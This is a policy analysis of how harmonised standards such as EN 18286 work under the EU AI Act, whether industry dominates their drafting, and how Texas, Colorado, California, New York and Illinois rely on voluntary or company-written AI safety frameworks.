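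In 2016 the Court held that they could, because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written it, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and it had legal effects only because the Commission had published its reference. The Court also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was of merchantable quality under the sales contract. By the same reasoning, a court hearing a rejected applicant's discrimination claim probably wouldn't be bound by the vendor's presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

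The European Commission concedes that the judgment makes it responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the work and for checking the result before citing it. It has since issued guidance for its officials on when to publish a reference, and it now cites standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. Closer review should produce better standards, but it can also further delay those that are already late.

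In the second case, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, both non-profits, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright and commercial interests. In 2024 the Court overturned the refusal. It held that the rule of law requires free access to the law, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

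The Commission reads this judgment narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, but argues that an AI standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. On this view, the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and the Commission says it must refuse access to them to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

This is a plausible reading, since an uncited draft binds nobody. But it means the public's right to see a standard is strongest when it is too late to influence it. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, though it comes after the committee has made most of its choices. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in this process. Access to finished standards isn't automatic either. iTeh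 Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the first AI Act standard, lists it as a PDF for purchase.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

That standard is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

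EN 18286 is a management-system standard that supports Article 17 of the Act. That article requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have documented policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. In the October 2025 enquiry draft, Annex ZA matched the standard's clauses to all thirteen items in Article 17(1), from the strategy for compliance to the allocation of responsibility among staff. It also covered the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation, but not Article 17(2), which lets providers scale the management system to their size. The draft also listed Article 72, on monitoring after sale.

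For the hiring vendor, some of the draft's main requirements would look like this:

| Duty in Article 17(1) | What the vendor has to do under the draft |
|---|---|
| Testing | Write reproducible test procedures with limits for acceptable results, and decide how often to validate the software |
| Data management | Document how it collects, labels, filters, stores and deletes data such as old CVs |
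| Risk management | Run a risk-management system, with a presumption only if that system complies with Article 9 |
| Resources | Provide competent staff, equipment and time, and check its suppliers |
| Accountability | Assign responsibility for the quality system, including at the level of top management |

Some of the draft's requirements are stricter than an annual audit. The vendor must validate the software before release even when a modification is too small to trigger a new conformity assessment, so a vendor that ships a new model every month would have to validate it every month.

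The main weakness is that the vendor sets the limits. The draft requires the vendor to define "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting its test results, but gives no values. Suppose the vendor decides that the software passes if women's selection rate is at least 65 per cent of men's. Software that reaches 70 per cent then passes, and another tester can reproduce the result. The vendor must derive its specifications from the law and its risk assessment, so an auditor could ask how it arrived at 65 per cent, but the draft contains no figure against which to check the answer.

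The draft uses recruitment software as an example, and describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" for finding out which of its effects to investigate. But the clause this example illustrates only recommends that the provider "should consider" consultation, so a vendor that consulted nobody could still conform.

A vendor that follows EN 18286 will have a useful, orderly way of finding and fixing problems, but the standard doesn't determine how accurate or fair the software must be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI, and notes that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning. Whether consumers get these safeguards depends largely on limits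 that each provider chooses or that other standards have yet to supply.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The European Commission assessed the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, against Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in what their management systems are for. Accepting it would have been convenient for companies like Workday, which obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while the European committee was still drafting its own standard.

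In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A biased ranking of applicants counts as a risk to the vendor if the vendor could lose customers or be sued over it. Under the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, including harm to the rights of applicants who will never do business with the vendor. The draft standard prEN 18286 uses the AI Act's definition. It also defines quality as compliance with regulation, whereas ISO 9001 includes customer expectations.

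The difference may be smaller in practice than in the definitions. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, and CEN-CENELEC adapted several of the draft's clauses from it, so a company with a certificate will already have done some of the work for EN 18286. But an organisation that sets its own objectives can decide how much weight to give the people it might harm, and the Commission had good reason not to leave that decision to providers.

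### EN 18286 against the Commission's own criteria

Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 does badly on this criterion because most of its requirements are for actions by the provider or its top management, and a whole clause covers resources and competence.

Article 17 requires a quality management system that explicitly includes resource management and an accountability framework, so a standard that covered only the properties of software could not support it. A criterion based on product properties makes sense for standards on toys or machinery, where a product either has sharp edges or doesn't, but it would be unreasonable to reject EN 18286 for covering what the law requires.

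The reply doesn't address the other criteria as easily. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should show objectively that a product meets the law. The draft requires reproducible tests but lets the provider choose the pass mark. This is also defensible, because the standard applies to every sector and no single threshold would suit them all. But another standard must then provide the limits, or at least a method for setting them.

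Of the planned standards named in the prEN 18286 draft, the most important for hiring software are probably those on data quality (prEN 18284), bias (prEN 18283), and accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2). The bias standard is a supporting document that the data quality standard refers to, and the draft warns that not all harmonised standards will have an Annex ZA or appear in the Official Journal. If these standards also require providers to choose suitable limits and record the results, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity for every requirement without meeting any threshold set by someone else.

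The management standard may have come first because its drafters could build on ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and because people from different industries find it easier to agree that someone should be responsible for testing than to agree on what counts as a pass.

### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission's 2023 request set an April 2025 deadline to give companies time to prepare before most of the high-risk duties took effect in August 2026. The committee missed it by a wide margin. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

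CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains the changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the wider working groups would then see them for information and final comments. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and address any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

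CEN and CENELEC describe these measures as exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry stays open to everyone. Even so, they may publish a standard with a serious flaw that someone identified during the enquiry. If the Commission cites that version, providers could rely on it until a replacement arrives. The Commission's review then becomes the main safeguard, but the Commission is itself under pressure to get standards into use.

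The measures came too late to keep the original timetable. In July 2026 EU legislators adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. This gave the hiring vendor 16 more months. According to the regulation's preamble, delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures made compliance more burdensome than expected.

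The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Delays in writing the standards could then have postponed the duties until a final deadline. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are not ready.

The delay should not have been legally necessary, because harmonised standards are voluntary. The prEN 18286 draft notes that the essential requirements are worded so that providers can assess conformity without such standards. A vendor could have tested its software, justified its methods and relied on the text of the Act. Legislators evidently doubted that enough companies could do this at a reasonable cost. They may have been right, but job applicants will wait longer for the Act's protection because a standard was late.

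In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to the whole standardisation system, to speed it up and give smaller companies a larger part in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The AI standards still in preparation may well arrive before those reforms do. Biometric providers have the most to lose if they don't, because EN 18286 alone doesn't cover enough of the Act for these providers to avoid using a notified body.

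## Who drafts Europe's AI standards, and whether industry controls them

A cited standard largely settles what the AI Act requires in practice, so AI companies have good reason to want to influence the standard's text. Critics say the European process suffers from regulatory capture, in which regulated companies control the rules or their enforcement. This accusation usually combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

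- Industry is numerous in the committee. To show this, one needs a list of members with their employers and, for consultants, their clients.
- Industry decides the text. This takes records of who wrote the drafts, whose comments the committee accepted over whose objections, and how the national delegations voted.
- The text is weaker as a result. This takes a comparison with an earlier draft, or with what a different group would have written, and some reason to think that industry caused the difference.

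The first claim can be true without the other two. One well-prepared editor may shape a standard more than ten members who rarely speak. A standard can also be weak for reasons largely unrelated to lobbying. EN 18286 lets the hiring vendor choose its own test limits, but a committee of consumer advocates might have done the same in a standard that covers every sector.

### Two counts of the same committee

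CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of JTC 21, so outsiders have had to reconstruct it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, compiled a list of 143 people for its January 2025 report *Bias baked in*. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles, then added people whom others described as members and a few more from sources such as conference biographies. Corporations employed 54 of the 143 and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society.

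More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. But most of the European companies had one person each on the list, while Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees.

The committee's inclusiveness group, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads, launched a questionnaire in March 2025 on members' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

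| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Committee questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Searched LinkedIn and other public sources | Asked the members |
| People covered | 143 | The Commission gave no figure |
| Corporations and consultancies | 55% | Apparently less than half |
| Academics and think tanks | 16% | Part of the "more than half" |
| Civil society | 9% | Part of the "more than half" |
| Others | 20% | Public authorities and independents are part of the "more than half" |

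The two results differ less than they seem to. In the first count, 45 per cent of the people worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy, so a modest difference in method would be enough to raise that share above half.

One such difference is in coverage, since the list has 143 people and the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including everyone on the list, the researchers missed 57, and the true share from corporations and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some kinds of member report their membership more than others. That may be optimistic, because a consultant who sells advice on AI has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee.

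The questionnaire has similar problems. Members who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to answer it, and a freelance consultant might reasonably claim to be independent. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public can't check how many people replied. Two months before the questionnaire, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

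Industry is therefore probably the largest group on either count, with around half of the members. Neither count measures how much each person does. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. A committee with balanced membership could still have its standards written by people who work for large companies.

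### Fees, delegations and votes

An expert who wants to take part normally joins a national standards body, pays its membership fee and asks for a place in its delegation. Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels. A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national body in each of them. One anonymous expert described a meeting at which people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. This is only an anecdote, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from one company supporting each other while representing different countries.

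National delegations vote on the drafts, and each presents the position its national committee has agreed. The composition of those committees may therefore matter more than that of JTC 21. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry holds more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, while civil society has 4 per cent of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. The European Commission (2023) describes an amendment to EU law that strengthens the role of national standards bodies to keep decisions balanced. The amendment can stop a multinational from outvoting whole countries at the European level, but it does not reduce the influence that company may already have on a national committee.

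Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They must present the position their national body has agreed, so they can't simply vote in Microsoft's interest. One committee member thought they could still influence others through how they abstain or when they ask a question. In February 2024 the committee held a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. The European Commission responded to criticism by pointing out that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that the next plenary was at a university in Bath. The venue is weak evidence of control, since hosting a meeting brings no extra vote.

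EU law also lets four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers comment and join the discussion, but they can't vote. The Commission funds them, with average annual grants of €1.65 million for Small Business Standards (SBS), €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. The total, about €4.2 million a year, has to cover their work on every kind of standard, including those for toys and tattooing.

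The European Commission cites its own evaluation, which found that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the money often insufficient. Both may be right, because a grant can cover an organisation's current work and still be far too small to put an expert in every meeting. Money isn't the only obstacle, since one non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to the committee's documents.

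Even so, these organisations take an active part in the work. SBS leads the working group that handles the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, also takes part and is probably the closest thing rejected job applicants have to a representative.

### Evidence in the text itself

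The best-documented dispute over the text concerns the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to make it the AI Act's standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also editing the European document. European experts objected that the international standard did not fit the Act. The two sides agreed to go through it line by line, keep what matched the Act and change the rest. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

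On the main point, at least, the companies lost and the European drafting made the text stronger. The Commission rejected the international standard, and the draft of EN 18286 used the Act's definition of risk instead of ISO's. The same expert thought ISO's definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit, and said nobody had challenged it in the international committee.

But companies still had a great deal of influence over the starting point. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was preparing closely resembled international ones. The committee's public progress chart named editors for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven editors represented corporations. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the drafting, explained that a company with an internal policy can submit it as the first contribution,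 and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Others then have to argue for every departure from it.

A weakened clause would often be hard to recognise. According to the expert who sat on both committees, technology companies lobbied at the international level to keep provisions as recommendations, because requirements cost them money. In Europe, the same pressure might turn a requirement ("shall") into a recommendation ("should"). The draft of EN 18286, for example, recommends consulting workers. This may be a requirement that someone softened, or it may always have been a recommendation, to which a union expert managed to add the example that calls consultation essential. Nobody outside the committee can tell which without the earlier drafts and the comments on them.

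Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of deliberately delaying the work to keep it in the international committees. The hiring vendor certainly benefited from the delay, but that is not good evidence of intent, because any consensus process is slow when its members disagree about fundamentals. The uncertainty also hurts small companies.

It is therefore hard to conclude that industry has weakened the standards overall. The claim that it influenced the drafting is well supported, though mostly by a campaign group's interviews, many of them anonymous. The only standard cited so far covers management systems, where providers were always going to have a lot of freedom. The standards on data quality, bias and accuracy will be a better test, because numerical limits in them could force a vendor to change its software.

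### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The public can't see most of the records that would settle these questions. CEN-CENELEC's internal rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. Under its code of conduct, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes must not reveal who else took part, or who employs those people, without prior consent. The online membership list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who is paying them.

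The European Commission defended this secrecy by citing personal data protection and copyright, and suggested that anyone interested could register with a national body and ask to take part. Data protection is a reason to withhold names, but it is weak grounds for withholding the number of experts from each company, at least for large companies, and it doesn't apply to the technical arguments in the minutes.

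In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that hosts the quality management standard. The organisation complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. The Commission answered the request in August that it held no documents on the experts' affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

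The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. It proposed that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and do more to balance the interests in the committee.

The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The European Commission replied in February 2026, rejecting the comparison between JTC 21 and expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that if the same rule applied to JTC 21, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a good objection to copying the rules in full, but it doesn't address the more modest demand for disclosure, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's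 business model.

In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but considered the transparency of the process unresolved. The Court of Justice had required disclosure of finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest could also override secrecy for agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

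In the decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

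Supporters of the present system can fairly cite the decision as evidence that the Commission supervises the work properly, but it is much weaker evidence that industry does not control the text. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, not private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. An official can also review a standard carefully without knowing which company proposed a particular clause.

### Industry expertise and fundamental rights

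The main argument for letting industry draft the standards is that it has the necessary knowledge. To write a reproducible test for hidden instructions in CVs, a committee needs people who have built CV-screening systems and seen them fail, and most of those people work for companies. The European Commission adds that private organisations are the main users of these standards, so it seems reasonable for them to participate actively. Companies can warn the committee that a test would cost too much or that no tool exists to run it. They are presumably also more likely to adopt a standard they helped write.

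Industry associations go further and present the system as a success. DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) credits industry-led drafting with keeping pace with innovation while reducing compliance costs. DIGITALEUROPE represents the technology industry, and at least two JTC 21 experts also work for it. Its *Less paper, more standards* (2025) blames delays on the Commission's slow citation of finished standards. That explanation doesn't fit the AI standards well, because the first one took about three years from the Commission's original request to adoption in July 2026, then about three months to its application as a harmonised standard.

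CEN and CENELEC (2025) warn that if the Commission wrote common specifications itself, the process could be less transparent and the result less practical, because fewer independent experts would have contributed. The point about practicality is fair, but the one about transparency is harder to accept because CEN and CENELEC don't publish their minutes or their members' employers, although they do hold a public enquiry on each draft.

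These arguments are strongest for technical methods and weakest for fundamental rights. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two researchers cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observe that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered things like whether a toy burns too easily, which an engineer can measure, and almost everyone agrees which result is better. Fundamental rights raise political questions, such as how large a gap between men's and women's selection rates is acceptable and who should bear the cost of closing it. Experience in building ranking software gives no special authority to answer those questions.

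Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long taken part in standardisation, accepts that standards are useful for technical detail but objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) makes a similar case. BEUC wants product laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. It also wants the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's legislative proposals, to make sure that new proposals don't delegate lawmaking to those bodies.

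The Commission answers that its request required expertise in fundamental rights, and that more experts in law and rights have joined this committee than is usual for product safety. Their involvement probably improves the drafts, but it doesn't address the committee's lack of authority. Even if companies, unions and consumer groups were perfectly balanced on the committee, nobody would have elected its members to decide how much unequal treatment the law allows.

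Karen Yeung and colleagues have proposed a twin-track approach. For hiring software, the committee could specify how to measure selection rates, how many test CVs to use and how to report uncertainty. A public body would then decide what gap in those rates is too large, after a process that applicants and employers could follow and challenge.

Even with this division, technical choices could still favour one side. If the committee chose a small sample, for instance, software with a real gap would pass more often by luck, so the public body would need enough technical staff to understand the method. It might also struggle to choose a limit that works for both nurses and software engineers. But people would know who had chosen the limit and could hold that body to account.

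### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the 2012 one. Guillaume Roty, the head of its standards policy unit, had set out the aims at a hearing in March. According to highlights from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), the aims were to speed up standards work, share responsibility for the system's responsiveness between the Commission and the standards bodies, improve participation and implement the Court's rulings on access.

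Several of the changes would bring in more private authors. EUbusiness reports that the Commission wants to rely more on technical specifications from outside the official European system, under defined conditions and safeguards. It would also let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, and let companies use interim documents to support claims of conformity before the full standard is ready. The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, which is still about twice as long as it originally allowed for the AI standards.

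The final law could bring useful expertise into AI standards if it requires openness and balance from the consortia that write outside specifications. If it mainly requires technical quality, a small group of companies could write a document that gains legal weight with less outside scrutiny than JTC 21 receives. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source organisations to benefit significantly, so the new specifications need not all come from large companies.

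Common specifications would instead move authorship towards the Commission, but the proposal calls them a "targeted fallback measure". This is close to CEN and CENELEC's request that the Commission use them only in exceptional cases and under clear conditions. The Commission has not planned any for the AI Act, even though the Act's standards are badly late, so a clearer rule may not lead to many more of them.

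The participation duties would change who drafts the standards. European and national standards organisations would have stronger obligations to ensure that small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities take part effectively. Extending the duty to national bodies is important because they cast the votes. Whether it works will depend on what counts as effective participation. A national committee could invite more consumer groups but leave them without the money to attend or enough votes to change its position.

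The proposal also includes transparency and accountability requirements, and would create free public repositories of standards developed under EU law. Free access would help a rejected applicant's lawyer find out what the vendor had to do. It would be possible to see who wrote a standard only if the transparency requirements covered affiliations, consultants' clients and the drafting record, all of which the Ombudsman's inquiry left for the Commission to pursue.

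Overall, the proposal seems to expand private authorship of standards and attach more conditions to it. Small businesses, which the Commission presents as beneficiaries, are not yet convinced. The association SMEunited complained in a press release, published by EUbusiness as *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could reduce small companies' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. Two months later, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small companies. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the text and can change any of it.

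## Laws that accept voluntary frameworks or a company's own safety rules

Texas's AI law names a voluntary framework and gives some protection to companies that follow it. California, New York and Illinois rely on industry more directly by requiring the largest AI developers to write and follow their own safety rules. American states have no equivalent of the EU's procedure for reviewing and citing a standard.

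### The Texas defence

DLA Piper (2025) lists substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework as one of the Texas law's safe harbours. On that reading, the hiring vendor could defend itself just by showing that it had followed NIST's profile.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, gives companies only limited protection for following a voluntary framework. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways: through feedback from someone who believes there is a violation, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review requires the company to substantially comply with NIST's profile or an equivalent. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes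 the provision as a defence of self-discovery, which fits the wording. A vendor that found the violation through testing would have this defence even if it had never opened NIST's documents, but a vendor that followed NIST and never found the violation would not.

The vendor also has little need for a defence. Texas prohibits AI that a company develops or deploys "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent. Software that recommends women at 70 per cent of the rate for men therefore doesn't break this law on that figure alone. A company that intended to discriminate would probably know it without an internal review, though a review might show its managers what one employee had done.

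Only the attorney general can sue under the main provisions, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it couldn't, with more for each day a violation continues. The Act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless someone shows otherwise, whether or not the defendant followed a framework. Because companies already have these protections, following NIST's framework adds rather little to their legal defense.

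### What became of Colorado's version

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave NIST's AI Risk Management Framework a bigger role. Companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, had to take reasonable care to protect them from discrimination by the software. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), companies could show this care by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with the framework. That option would have been useful to employers because they could be liable for discrimination they didn't intend.

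No employer was able to use it. A federal court stayed enforcement of the Colorado AI Act in April 2026, in a case where the US Department of Justice and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act's constitutionality, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

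Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk-management programme and the defences, and leaves discrimination to older laws. Companies have less need of the defence now that the duty is gone. But the repeal also means no court will decide whether a company with a NIST-consistent programme and a biased ranking had taken reasonable care.

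### Substantial compliance without a pass mark

Texas courts may still have to decide what it means to comply "substantially" with such a framework. NIST's framework has four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibility and setting policy, "map" means describing the system, its setting and the people it could harm, "measure" means testing, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the results. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to models that produce text or images, lists twelve risks and about 200 suggested actions, not all of which apply to every company.

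Suppose the hiring vendor carries out 180 of 200 applicable actions, but the 20 it skips include every test for bias. It has complied with 90 per cent of the profile by count, but has skipped the actions most relevant to a discrimination claim. A court could count actions, ask whether the company made an honest effort overall, or look only at the actions that bear on the alleged violation. The last approach seems most sensible, because the defence is supposed to reward companies for looking for problems in the right places. Even under that approach, a vendor could measure the 70 per cent ratio, record a decision to accept it, and have both measured and managed the risk as NIST uses those words.

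The Act also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework but doesn't specify who has to recognise it, so a vendor would surely offer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. For NIST's profile, the Act refers to the "most recent version". If the federal government orders changes to the profile, as it has to the main framework, the Texas defence will change without a vote by the state legislature.

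### Developers that write their own rules

NIST's framework comes from a government agency, but *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) took frameworks that AI companies were already writing for themselves and made them mandatory. In the law's text, the legislature finds that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

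The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, so it doesn't reach an ordinary hiring vendor. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

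The developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. They include:

- how it uses national and international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds by which it decides that a model could be dangerous, and what it does when a model reaches one
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally

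The law doesn't set any of the thresholds. A developer could arguably cover the first topic by explaining why it had adopted none of the existing standards.

The developer must also implement the framework and comply with it. If it breaks its own rules, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the attorney general can bring the case. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, although it may redact trade secrets and security details. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

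Late in the process, legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and took risk assessments for internally used models out of public view, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic, one of the developers the law regulates, supported the bill.

### New York and Illinois

New York went through a similar process. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts.

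The bill's wording was also weakened, which drew less notice. The earlier text from the New York State Senate required developers to state their compliance requirements with "sufficient detail and specificity", which would have made vague frameworks much riskier for the developers who wrote them. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires only that the framework describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten topics as in California. However, the act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can write rules to implement the law and could use that power to decide how much detail is enough.

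Illinois copied most of California's text and added an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to check their compliance with its section on frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a significant change from self-reported compliance.

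| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Description of the ten topics | How the developer "approaches" them | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How the developer "approaches" them |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
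| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and limit its note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. The attorney general can also request the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

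All three laws could be short-lived. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as prime targets. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law.

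### Two developers with the same risk

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, release equally capable models with equally good safeguards. Each model scores 43 per cent on a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and each company has paid outsiders to attack its safeguards for 60 hours. Alder's framework requires 100 hours of attacks before it releases any model that scores above 40 per cent. Birch promises in its framework to assess relevant capabilities and apply mitigations in proportion to the risk.

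Alder has broken its framework, and an attorney general can prove it with two numbers from Alder's own files. To prove the same about Birch, the attorney general would need experts to testify that 60 hours was out of proportion, and Birch would find other experts to disagree. Both companies expose the public to the same risk, but Alder is much easier to find in breach because its promise was clearer.

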